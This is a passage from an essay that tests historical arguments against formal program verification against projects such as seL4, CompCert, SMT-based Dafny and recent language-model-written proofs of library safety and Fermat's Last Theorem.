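The division routine shows why. Suppose b holds 5, and a caller uses the routine to divide 17 by b and store the remainder in b. Then y and r refer to the same memory. The routine begins by setting r to 17, which also sets y to 17. On the first pass it subtracts y from r, and both become 0. The test y ≤ r now stays true, so the loop runs forever. The proof of divide is correct, but it relies on y staying the same when r changes.

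Large programs are prone to aliasing, in which two names refer to the same data, because they keep their data in lists and tables connected by pointers. A routine that writes through a pointer might damage data that another routine depends on. In the worst case, someone has to check every routine against every fact that any other routine needs. With 100 routines and 100 such facts, that makes 10,000 checks.

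John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 to address this problem. It adds a special kind of "and", written ∗. P ∗ Q means that memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one part and Q true of the other. An entry assertion for divide can then require y and r to be in separate parts. The call that uses b twice violates this requirement, so the proof of the calling program fails at that call.

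The logic also has a frame rule. If running C in a state where P holds leads to a state where Q holds, then running C where P ∗ R holds leads to Q ∗ R, provided C assigns to no variable that appears in R. A proof about the memory a routine uses therefore remains valid whatever the rest of memory contains. This restores Maurer's sum, but only for programs whose memory divides into separate parts.

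Refinement, an older technique, divides a proof by level of detail. Someone writes a simple description of what the system does, then a more detailed design, then the code. They prove that the design does only what the description allows, and that the code does only what the design allows. The code therefore does only what the description allows, so most later reasoning can use the simple description.

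### seL4, a kernel whose parts are entangled

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can bring down everything else. In the late 1970s a group at UCLA tried to verify a kernel, Secure Unix, by refinement. After five person-years they had finished 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs, and the simplifications they made for the proof had slowed the kernel by a factor of ten. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would have expected roughly this result.

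Thirty years later, *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) reported a complete proof for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. seL4 is a microkernel, so device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs.

The team used three levels of description. At the top level, the scheduler, which decides what runs next, may pick any thread that is ready to run. At the middle level, it searches a set of queues in order of priority. The bottom level is the C code, which implements the queues with pointers. The team proved in the proof assistant Isabelle that the middle level refines the top level and that the C code refines the middle level.

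The seL4 team proved functional correctness, which means that the C code can do only what the top-level specification permits. The kernel therefore never crashes, uses a null pointer or gets stuck in a system call. The team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the handling of memory caches and the hardware were correct. They also left out 1,200 lines of boot code, so the proof covered 7,500 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. The group reports in *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* that it has since extended the proof to the binary code and to several hardware platforms.

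Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. People wrote 165,000 lines of the proof. The usual figure of 200,000 includes proofs that tools generated, as Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's authors, points out in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025). Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a second kernel of the same kind would take 6 person-years.

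The seL4 proof was only partly a sum of small proofs. It goes function by function, but the functions share a great deal of data. A scheduler queue, for example, is a list in which each item points to its neighbours on both sides. The team had to show that the queue functions keep these links correct, and also that no other pointer operation in the kernel breaks them. They proved more than 150 such invariants, many connected with one another. Proving invariants took 80% of the effort in the refinement from the top level to the middle one, and showing that the two levels correspond took the other 20%.

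Separation logic would not have removed most of this work, because the kernel's data does not divide well into independent parts. seL4's *L4.verified* repository lists separation-logic specifications for selected system calls and for a language that describes systems running on the kernel. It lists the kernel's invariants and refinement proofs separately.

### CompCert, a compiler that comes apart

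CompCert, the C compiler that Csmith tested without finding errors in its verified core, was much easier to divide. According to Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), it translates a large subset of C into PowerPC assembly code in 14 passes, through 8 intermediate languages.

Each pass has its own theorem: if the input program never does anything undefined, such as reading beyond the end of an array, then the output program has the same observable behaviour. If one pass preserves behaviour from language A to language B, and the next from B to C, then together they preserve it from A to C. Leroy calls the proof of this step "trivial".

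The development came to 42,000 lines of Coq and took about 3 person-years. The compiler accounts for 14% of the lines, the language definitions for 10% and the correctness proof for 76%. A compiler pass needs 1,500 to 3,000 lines for its specification and proof.

Users still have to trust the formal definitions of C and of PowerPC assembly code, the unverified parser, assembler and linker, Coq itself, and the software that turns Coq definitions into an executable program. In a small set of benchmarks, the compiled code was on average 7% slower than code from the standard compiler GCC at its first level of optimisation, and 12% slower than at its second.

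One pass of Leroy's compiler has to fit a program's many temporary values into the processor's few registers, without giving the same register to two values that are needed at the same time. A well-known heuristic does this well but is hard to prove correct. Leroy left the heuristic unverified and instead wrote a small checker, which he proved correct, to check each of its results. If a result is wrong, the compiler stops, so bugs in the heuristic cannot cause a wrong translation.

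CompCert refutes the claim that small proofs can't add up to a large one. Its main theorem combines separate theorems about each compiler pass, and combining them takes almost no extra work.

### How proofs grow with size

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) measured how proof size grows with statement size in the seL4 proofs and the two largest software verifications in the Archive of Formal Proofs. These contain 15,018 lemmas and about 215,000 lines of proof. Proof size grew with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as long needed about four times as much proof. Their earlier work had found that effort rises in proportion to proof size.

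Heiser finds it intuitive that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. The work of proving an invariant depends on how much data can affect the code and how much other code can affect that data, and both grow with the system. He also calculates that dividing the system into modules would reduce the effort. If a specification of size S takes S² effort to verify, then k independent modules of size S/k take k·(S/k)², or S²/k, so ten modules would take a tenth of the effort.

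He calls this argument vastly oversimplified. The specifications of the modules would add up to more than the original one, and someone would have to prove that the modules work together. He doesn't think dividing the system into modules would help with seL4 at all, because there "almost everything is connected to everything else". He applies the square law to whole systems on the basis of only six examples, whereas Matichuk and colleagues measured it on statements inside finished projects.

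If proof size also grows with the square of specification size for whole kernels, a kernel with ten times seL4's specification would need a hundred times the proof. Scaling up from seL4's 11 person-years gives 1,100. Heiser wrote in a 2009 mailing list message, *seL4 kernel is formally verified*, that verification was "out of the question" for any kernel that isn't a microkernel.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that the parts of some systems are so entangled that verifying the whole takes far more work than verifying the parts separately. But they also claimed that real programs differ in kind from small ones. Quadratic growth in effort is steep, but it is not a difference in kind, and the seL4 proof refutes their claim.

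Heiser's message also suggested a way to verify bigger systems. Once a kernel is verified, the programs running on it are easier to reason about, because the kernel controls what each of them can access. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) includes a graph of one such system, a device that controls access to networks. The graph shows separate clusters joined by a few narrow connections, unlike the tangled graph of the kernel's own functions. The kernel's designers kept the entanglement inside the kernel and verified it there, so that other programmers could write modular code.

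### What a change costs

Klein and colleagues (2009) could not give a general formula for the cost of changing seL4, but they described what happened when they did it:

| Change to the kernel | Programming | Repairing the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations with no visible effect | small | small, roughly in proportion to the change |
| A system call that combines several existing ones | 1 day | less than 1 person-week |
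| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces, which changed 12% of the prototype's code and added another 37% | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the verification effort up to then |
| Reply capabilities (single-use permissions to answer a message), less than 5% of the code | no figure | about 1 person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |

These figures refute the claim that a modified program is no easier to verify than the original. Even the worst changes left most of the earlier work intact. But Maurer's forecast was also too optimistic. Reply capabilities were a small addition that broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and they required far more proof effort than the amount of code would suggest. The proof effort for a change depended mainly on how many invariants it disturbed, which fits the critics' view that small changes can have large effects.

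The team met the same problem when they proved that seL4 can keep one program's information secret from another. According to the 2014 paper, the proof took about 40.7 person-months, of which about 18.5 went into removing choices that the specification had left open and repairing the old proofs afterwards. The team proved secrecy for the top-level specification and used refinement to extend the result to the C code. They estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken far more work, at least 20 person-years.

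Leroy had worried that changes to definitions in the CompCert compiler would force him to rewrite many proofs from scratch. He reports in *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) that dividing the proofs into separate lemmas let him reuse large parts of them, even after he changed how he defined the languages' behaviour. But *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* warns that long proofs can cause problems whenever Coq, the supported processors or the compiler's internals change. Replacing a call to a function with the function's own code is a simple idea, but the pass that does it has about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof.

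De Millo and his coauthors were thinking of software whose specification changes daily or even hourly. If people write the proofs by hand, and a day of programming can require most of a week of proof repair, verification could not keep up. In that case, their objection holds as a point about the work required.

### Using a proof again

Maurer had offered to verify a two-page cheque-writing program for a fee of about $10,000. He admitted that the price made no commercial sense, and said he would do the proof only because much of the work was general and would make later proofs easier. De Millo and his coauthors denied that any of the work would carry over to later proofs.

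Much of the work on CompCert is reused. About 10,000 lines of its Coq code are common to all its languages and passes, including the theory of machine arithmetic and the model of memory. Several passes analyse how data moves through a program, using a single general algorithm that Leroy proved correct once. When he adapted the compiler to ARM processors, he had to rework the selection of instructions, the conventions for calling functions and the use of registers, but most other parts did not depend on the processor. CompCert now supports five processor architectures, and only some of its modules differ between them. Another group released an ARM update to its modified version, Chamois CompCert (2026), in July.

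The project's growth also suggests that later work took less effort per line. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, gave the total as 50,000 lines of Coq and 4 person-years. By 2018 it had reached about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. These totals are rough, and the sources may count lines differently, but they give no sign that each new feature meant starting afresh.

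CompCert's main theorem is an even stronger counterexample, because it applies to every program the compiler accepts. If someone proves that a C program meets its specification, the theorem extends that result to the compiled code, with no new proof about the compiler. This refutes the claim that a verification cannot transfer to any other program. People can reuse a proof wherever programs share a component, a definition or a tool.

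### Programs made to be proved

The designers of both projects intended from the start to prove them correct, an advantage that ordinary software lacks. The seL4 team kept interrupts off for most of the time the kernel was running and checked for them at a few chosen points. They verified the kernel only for a single processor. They avoided several common features of C, such as calling functions through pointers and taking the address of a local variable. During the first refinement they made about 300 changes to the top-level specification and 200 to the middle one, about half of them to make the proof easier.

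Unlike the UCLA group, the team did not have to give up speed. Its optimised C code sent a message in 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly in a similar kernel, though that C code was not yet part of the verified version.

Leroy wrote the verified parts of CompCert in Coq's own language and split the compiler into more steps than usual to simplify the proofs. A compiler is also a good choice for verification because the core of its specification is short: the compiled program must do what the source program does.

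In their 1979 reply to the letters, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that verifiers had stopped trying to handle all programs and were concentrating on ones that are "verifiable". That describes seL4 and CompCert well. The six verified systems in Heiser's comparison all have fewer than 9,000 lines of code. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had also said that specifications of real systems are often of the same order of magnitude as the systems, and seL4's top-level specification has 4,900 lines.

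Their claim that real systems are not built from tidy algorithms has therefore proved true of most software, but untidy code does not necessarily put a system beyond proof. Leroy's checker makes it safe to use a complicated routine that nobody has verified. In the network device that Klein and colleagues drew, two components each contain a whole copy of Linux, and the kernel prevents either from changing the other's memory. People can rely on that boundary without verifying Linux. Neither project tested this approach on the billing, scheduling and ticketing systems named in the original argument.

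Abramson's prediction can be judged in the same way. If Euclid can stand for any language designed with proof in mind, CompCert refutes the prediction for compilers, because Coq is such a language. seL4 is written in C, which is harder to reason about than Euclid was meant to be, so the choice of language did not make that proof easier. But seL4 leaves out the file system, the network software and nearly all the device drivers, so it counts against the prediction only if a microkernel is an operating system.

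## The argument that formal proofs are too long and cannot be automated

The proofs of seL4 and CompCert took experts years, so verification could become common only if computers did most of the proving. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues called fully automated verifying systems "out of the question". They argued that formal proofs of mathematical theorems can be immensely long, that proofs about programs would be no shorter or cleaner, and that computers have limited time, energy and space.

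Proponents of verification mostly accepted that it could not be fully automated. Ralph London, whom the critics cited as a proponent, doubted that anyone could build a reliable "out-to-lunch" system, one that would verify programs unattended. Another group had proposed teams of "grunt mathematicians" to check the verification conditions by hand. Even Maurer, in his letter to Communications of the ACM, granted that full automation was impossible for all but the simplest classes of programs. He didn't think this mattered, because a verifier that needed human help could still be useful.

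### The computer that would fill the universe

The critics' most striking evidence came from a lecture by the complexity theorist Albert Meyer. A computer that could decide the truth of any formula up to about a thousand bits long in a simple logical language would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons and connected by infinitely thin wires.

Larry Stockmeyer included this theorem in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and he and Meyer later published it as *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic* (2002). The formulas concern whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers, such as the statement that every set with at least one member has a smallest member. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed that a circuit able to determine whether any given formula of up to 610 symbols is true needs at least 10^125 gates, roughly the number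 of protons it would take to fill the observable universe.

Their proof uses short formulas to describe a function that only an enormous circuit can compute. Most functions that turn a few hundred bits into a yes or a no need enormous circuits, because there are far more such functions than small circuits. A short formula can define one of them as the first, in a certain order, that no small circuit computes, and state that its answer for a given input is yes. A circuit that could decide whether each such formula is true could therefore compute the function, so it must be enormous too.

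A similar argument applies to the length of proofs. Meyer had shown that the time needed to decide formulas of length n grows faster than any tower of powers of fixed height, such as 2^n or 2^(2^n). Suppose that every true formula of length n had a proof no longer than 2^(2^n) bits. A computer could then try every text up to that length until it found a proof of the formula or of its negation. This would take about 2^(2^(2^n)) attempts, which is also a tower of fixed height, so Meyer's theorem rules it out. Some short, true formulas therefore have only astronomically long proofs, and the first premise of the 1979 argument is correct regardless of future inventions.

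### Why most program proofs escape the bound

The theorem concerns a single machine that has to be right about *all* the formulas. For any one formula, a trivial circuit gives the right answer, because it only has to output "true" or "false". The bound therefore doesn't show which formulas are hard or how often anyone needs them. Maurer saw this at once and compared the argument to an old misuse of the halting problem, the claim that trying to prove *any* program correct must be futile because nobody can prove every correct program of under a thousand bits correct.

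In the 1990s, researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark wrote MONA, a program that decides formulas in the same language Stockmeyer and Meyer had studied. It inevitably fails on some short formulas, but its developers and others used it successfully on formulas from circuits, communication protocols and programs with pointers.

Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved a related bound in 1974 for statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication. Some true statements of length n have no proof shorter than 2^(2^(cn)), where c is a positive constant. Program verifiers use this kind of arithmetic constantly, to check counters and positions in arrays, but the bound does not apply to the conditions they typically check. The hard statements switch back and forth between "for every" and "there is", as in "for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d". These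 switches allow a short statement to describe a very long computation. A typical condition from a program has no switches. It might state that for every i and n, if i is less than n, then i + 1 is at most n.

The critics wrote that there was no reason to believe program proofs would be shorter than the worst proofs in mathematics. But people who write a program usually have some idea of why it works, and that idea has to be short enough to fit in their heads. The formal version is longer, but Maurer put the growth at ten to a hundred times. He cited an algebra proof that took a short paragraph in a textbook and 63 steps in formal logic.

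De Millo, Lipton and Perlis named a program that worked for no known reason. Reverse Cuthill–McKee is a method of rearranging a large table of numbers, most of them zero, so that the nonzero ones lie close to the diagonal. For years engineers knew only from experience that it did this better than the original Cuthill–McKee method. But any rearrangement leads to the right answer, and a better one only saves time and memory. The results could therefore be proved correct without proving that the method was better.

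Maurer's estimate also assumed that a proof could use lemmas, which are results proved once and then cited. Lemmas can make a proof vastly shorter. For example, if a proof is a chain of 100 short lemmas and each lemma after the first cites the one before it twice, writing the proof out in full would take 2^99 copies of the first lemma's proof, or about 6 × 10^29. The critics had quoted an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take 2,000 pages if it could assume set theory and elementary analysis, and that a proof from first principles would be almost inconceivably long. Maurer replied that nobody has to start from first principles every time.

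Maurer also thought that people underestimated computers. The critics had pointed to *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell needed three volumes of formal logic to cover elementary arithmetic. Maurer calculated that a computer of his day could check all 1,907 pages in less than two hours.

### Proved bounds and conjectured ones

Meyer, Stockmeyer, Fischer and Rabin proved their bounds, but many other claims that a problem is hard are conjectures, and one of the best known recently turned out to be false.

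3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition offers three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". With n variables there are 2^n choices, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, states that the time any method needs to solve 3-SAT must also grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2^(δn) for some fixed δ greater than zero.

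Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI had released a refutation of the hypothesis that month, that its AI had found the proof and Lean had checked it, and that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables, which the hypothesis had ruled out. This does not make 3-SAT easy, because a running time of 2^(n/log n), with the logarithm taken to base 2, is enough to contradict the hypothesis and still means more than 2^50,000 steps for a million variables. The P versus NP question, which asks whether 3-SAT can be solved in time that grows only as a power of n, remains open.

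The refutation therefore did little for verification directly, though it removed a possible argument against it, that logic problems of this kind must take exponential time. That argument was already weak, because the hypothesis was that some inputs take infeasible time, not that all do. For decades, while most experts believed the hypothesis, engineers were solving logic problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, taken from real chips and programs.

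### Solvers take over the tedious steps

The programs that did this are called SAT solvers. A solver guesses values for some variables and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination. This condition can rule out a vast number of choices the solver would otherwise have to try. SMT solvers add methods for arithmetic, arrays and other things programs use.

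Dafny is a programming language with a verifier that relies on an SMT solver. In Dafny, Hoare's division program looks like this:

```
method Divide(x: nat, y: nat) returns (q: nat, r: nat)
  requires y > 0
  ensures x == r + y * q && r < y
{
  r := x;
  q := 0;
  while y <= r
    invariant x == r + y * q
  {
    r := r - y;
    q := 1 + q;
  }
}
```

The programmer writes the entry assertion after "requires", the exit assertion after "ensures" and the loop invariant after "invariant". Dafny then turns each step of the proof into a search for a counterexample. For one pass of the loop, the solver looks for values with x = r + y·q and y ≤ r for which x is not equal to (r − y) + y·(1 + q). The last expression multiplies out to r + y·q, so no such values exist, and the step is proved. The programmer writes three lines of annotation instead of Hoare's twelve-line proof and doesn't see the remaining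 steps.

But solvers took over only the steps that Hoare had called tedious, and people still have to supply ideas such as the invariant. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) explains that when the solver fails on its own, users often have to add assertions, invariants and reasons for termination, and that most developers have never learned the logic this requires. People had to do even more in 1979, when Maurer said that they had to supply at least as much text about a real machine-language program as the program itself contained. On this evidence alone, the prediction that verification could not be fully automated would still have held after more than 40 years.

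### Language models supply the ideas

A language model can generate a candidate invariant or lemma much as it generates the next line of a program. The candidate is often wrong, but this does little harm because the proof assistant rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. In practice, the model generates a few steps, the proof assistant returns an error message or a list of what remains to be proved, and the model revises its attempt. This can repeat for thousands of rounds without human involvement.

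At first the models needed a lot of supervision. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could complete many complex proof steps independently but needed an engineer as a "project manager" to guide it through the whole proof. In February 2026, the verification company Theorem reported that it had translated all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean and proved the translation correct. This took about 2 person-days. The company estimated that it would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, about 350 times as long, though textbook material is tidier than working software.

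Other groups then tried harder material. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a set of Lean problems that require a model to write a specification, a program and a proof that the two match. ScienceToStartup's summary reports high success rates for both the specifications and the whole task. In October, *RAIN* (2026) described an agent that specialises in Rocq proofs. It proved more than 90% of the theorems its developers tried from a collection called Parcas. Parcas appeared after the underlying language model was released, so the model could not have memorised the proofs.

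*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) is closer to engineering practice. Modern processors save time by carrying out instructions out of program order, but they must not produce results that the processor's official rules forbid. The researchers proved in Rocq that a design with any number of cores meets this requirement, and AI agents wrote most of the proof scripts. The agents also noticed that the design allowed behaviour that the rules did not, and they proposed the correct fix. The researchers still instructed the agents and reviewed important definitions, including about 500 lines after one reorganisation of the code.

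### Turning 239 tests into theorems

None of these projects was an out-to-lunch system for ordinary software. The closest attempt was a study of 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic's security researchers and Theorem published on 22 October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, and their developers had not written them with proof in mind.

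OSS-Fuzz tests software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. For each library, programmers write one or more small test programs that pass each input, a string of bytes, to the library. Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the possible strings. There are about 10^24 strings of just ten bytes, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take 38 billion years.

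The researchers automatically converted each of these test programs into a formal specification, and Claude then had to prove that the program would work on every input, not just those the fuzzer generated. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 test programs that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, for any input of less than 64 MB.

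Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that the proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq. Keles (2026) puts the figure at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) also gives 180 million. Anthropic and Theorem released the proofs, so other people can run the check. Another research group thanks them for the release in *Pre-QED* (2026).

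While trying to prove that the programs could not fail, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which can let an attacker take control of the program.

The bugs bear on another prediction from 1979. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who keeps changing a program and resubmitting it to an automatic verifier, only to get the message "NOT VERIFIED" each time. They thought that any large enough human creation is imperfect, and so "the message will never read 'VERIFIED.'" They were right that real programs contain errors, even after years of testing. But a program has a finite number of errors, and people and machines can fix them. A sound checker cannot accept a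 no-crash proof for a program that crashes within the stated limits, so 239 accepted proofs show that the message can sometimes read "VERIFIED."

The study has considerable limits. The proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is much less common in computers and servers than Intel's x86. They rely on a formal model of the processor and of Linux, and if the model is wrong, the real program may still crash. They do not cover programs that run several threads at once, libraries that a program loads while it is running, or faulty hardware. They also apply only to the parts of a library that the test program uses.

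Another group soon went beyond RISC-V. On 30 October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a Linux process running an x86 program from start to finish, including the standard C library compiled into it. The two companies, which combined AI models with expert guidance, believe it is the first published proof of its kind. Because it covers a single program, it shows that x86 programs can be verified, but not yet that such proofs can be produced by the hundred.

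The strength of the property matters more. A library that never crashed would satisfy this one even if it turned every picture upside down. OpenNET describes two other cases in which Claude proved something stronger. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows the published standard for its format. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then ran 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences, about 850, were all in known edge cases.

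The prediction that automatic verification was out of the question has therefore proved wrong for an important class of properties. "This program never crashes" means the same thing for every program, so people can write the specification once and let a machine find the proofs. Verifying a program's full behaviour requires a person or machine to state what that program should do, and there the evidence against the prediction is limited to a few projects. Turing's theorem implies that no verifier can work for every program, but it doesn't rule out one that works for most of the programs people write.

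### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

The critics' argument started from mathematics, where a machine has now also written a proof of a length that once seemed absurd. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages that relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic released a formal version that Claude had written in 11 days. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. At 50 lines to a page, it would fill 260,000 pages, 130 times the 2,000 pages the critics quoted for Ramanujan's conjecture. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the formal proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark in 2005, at about 60,000 lines.

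The first attempts failed. Dozens of copies of Claude worked at the same time and made some early progress, but they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng of Anthropic and his colleagues at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me keeps a map of all the theorems and their dependencies, so each agent can see which results would be useful to prove next. It stores statements separately from proofs, so an agent can use a theorem without loading its proof. It also keeps a plain-language description of every theorem, which helps agents find and reuse earlier results.

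This is the same idea as Maurer's subroutines, and it meant that no agent had to understand all 13 million lines. Peng's mathematical guidance consisted of occasional remarks about which part to do next.

Claude was following a known proof, three other mathematicians' simplified version of Wiles's argument. The project therefore shows that machines can write out an enormous formal proof when people already know why the theorem is true, but not that they can work out why it is true. The study of the 123 libraries is better evidence on that point, because nobody had written down why those libraries would never crash, and many of them could.

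### Comparing the proof-to-code ratios

The critics' imaginary verifier turned a 300-line program into a 20,000-line proof, and they clearly meant this to sound ridiculous. Real projects compare with it as follows:

| | Program | Proof | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example imagined in 1979 | 300 lines | 20,000 lines | 67 to 1 |
| CompCert (2009) | 14% of the development | 76% of the development | about 5 to 1 |
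| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 to 1 |
| A compiled program in the OSS-Fuzz study | 18,000 machine instructions | about 600,000 lines | 33 lines per instruction |

People usually quote the seL4 figures, as *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) does. Counting only the lines that people wrote and the C code that the proof covered gives almost the same result, 22 to 1. For CompCert, Dafny gives a higher ratio, 8 to 1, presumably because it counts differently or refers to a later version.

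The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because one line of C usually becomes several machine instructions. If it became six on average, 18,000 instructions would correspond to 3,000 lines of C, and the ratio would be 200 to 1, three times the ratio in the critics' hypothetical example. The proofs also establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does exactly what its specification permits, while most of the OSS-Fuzz proofs show only that a program does not crash. However, a proof about compiled code doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, as the original seL4 proof did.

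The amount of reasoning in a "line of proof" also varies. In Rocq, a person can type the single word "lia" to have a fact about whole numbers proved automatically, and the resulting proof can be far longer than the word. Twenty thousand lines of finished logical steps might therefore correspond to a few hundred lines that a person typed. People also have reason to keep their proofs short, because they have to write and later repair them, whereas a language model can easily write out the same argument 50 times. Part of the enormous length of the OSS-Fuzz proofs may come from this repetition, and part from the amount of detail in machine code.

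Formal proofs of real programs are very long, as predicted, and machines have made them even longer. But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong to conclude that this length would make formal verification unworkable. They assumed that people would have to write and read the proofs. Now a machine can write them and a small kernel can check them. Long proofs still take computer memory and time, but length no longer determines whether a proof can be produced.

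The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is good enough to establish that the theorem is true, but other mathematicians won't necessarily want to maintain it, which limits what people can do with it. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that none of the proof's 13 million lines can enter Mathlib, Lean's shared library, in their present form. Mathlib's reviewers are reluctant to review AI-generated code, most of which is poor, and the library does not accept reviews by AI. It already had about 3,000 proposed changes open.

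### What a proof costs

Some people who thought automatic proof was possible in principle still expected it to cost too much. Maurer wrote that proving programs correct had gone "from being impossible to being merely hideously expensive". He quoted $10,000 for a two-page program, around $45,000 in today's money, provided that someone explained to him how the program worked and that he was not held responsible for mistakes in the Cobol manuals.

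The best-known version of the argument that verification takes too much work is in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), an essay by Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. Brooks predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade, and program verification was one of the candidates he considered. He thought it was a powerful idea that would be very important for things like secure operating-system kernels, but he didn't expect it to save labour. Verification took so much work that only a few substantial programs had been verified, and it could reduce testing but not replace it.

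For proofs written by hand, Brooks's prediction held well beyond the ten years it covered. The seL4 team spent 20 person-years on proof work, which comes to about 435 lines of C verified per person-year, or two per working day. Brooks also guessed correctly where such an effort would be worthwhile, since seL4 is a secure kernel.

Language models have sharply reduced the human work that formal proofs require. In July 2025, Category Labs proved that any transaction its blockchain accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks by hand. A year later, the company thought AI agents could do more than 95% of that work and bring the time below one week. This is an estimate, as is the manual effort that Theorem compared with its own two days of work. But both are consistent with what happened with Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had expected to need years to formalize.

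Computing also costs money. The Fermat proof used about six billion output tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. At $10 per million output tokens, a proof of that size would cost $60,000, not counting the text the models had to read. That is a lot for one theorem, but very little compared with years of work by a team of experts. It also makes Maurer's price seem less strange, although his was for two pages of Cobol.

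The claim that proofs take too much work held for about 45 years and is now failing for some kinds of proof. It has failed most clearly where the specification is simple, as in proofs that a program won't crash, or already exists, as in proofs of a famous theorem. Nobody has yet published comparable figures for the billing and ticketing systems the critics had in mind, so the claim remains untested there.

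Brooks also had a doubt that making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve. He thought that the hardest part of making software was deciding exactly what it should do, and that even a perfect proof could only show that a program met its specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, report that they now see the same difficulty in their own projects. They write that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

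## The argument that a proof misses the real need and the real machine

Making proofs easier to produce does not address two older objections. One is that a specification may not describe what people need, so a program can meet it exactly and still do the wrong thing. The other is that a proof concerns an idealised machine, and a real machine may behave differently even when the specification is perfect. Critics have often conflated these objections, which rest on different evidence and have different remedies.

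### From what people want to what they write down

People's requirements for a program start out informal, and a program is formal. De Millo and colleagues concluded in 1979 that the step from one to the other must be informal, so no formal proof can cover it. They thought this so obvious that they were distressed to find it controversial. They added that, as antiformalists, they did not object to verification on this ground, but only wondered how people who insisted on formal rigour could accept such a step.

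They also argued that checking a program against its specification is worthwhile only if people derive the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, its programmers change it with the specification in mind, or change the specification in light of what the program did, so the two may agree only because people adjusted each to fit the other. The seL4 team's hundreds of changes to its specifications show that this happens in verified projects too. But the objection is too strong, because anyone can read Hoare's specification for division, x = r + y·q with r less than y, and see that it describes division, however its author arrived at it.

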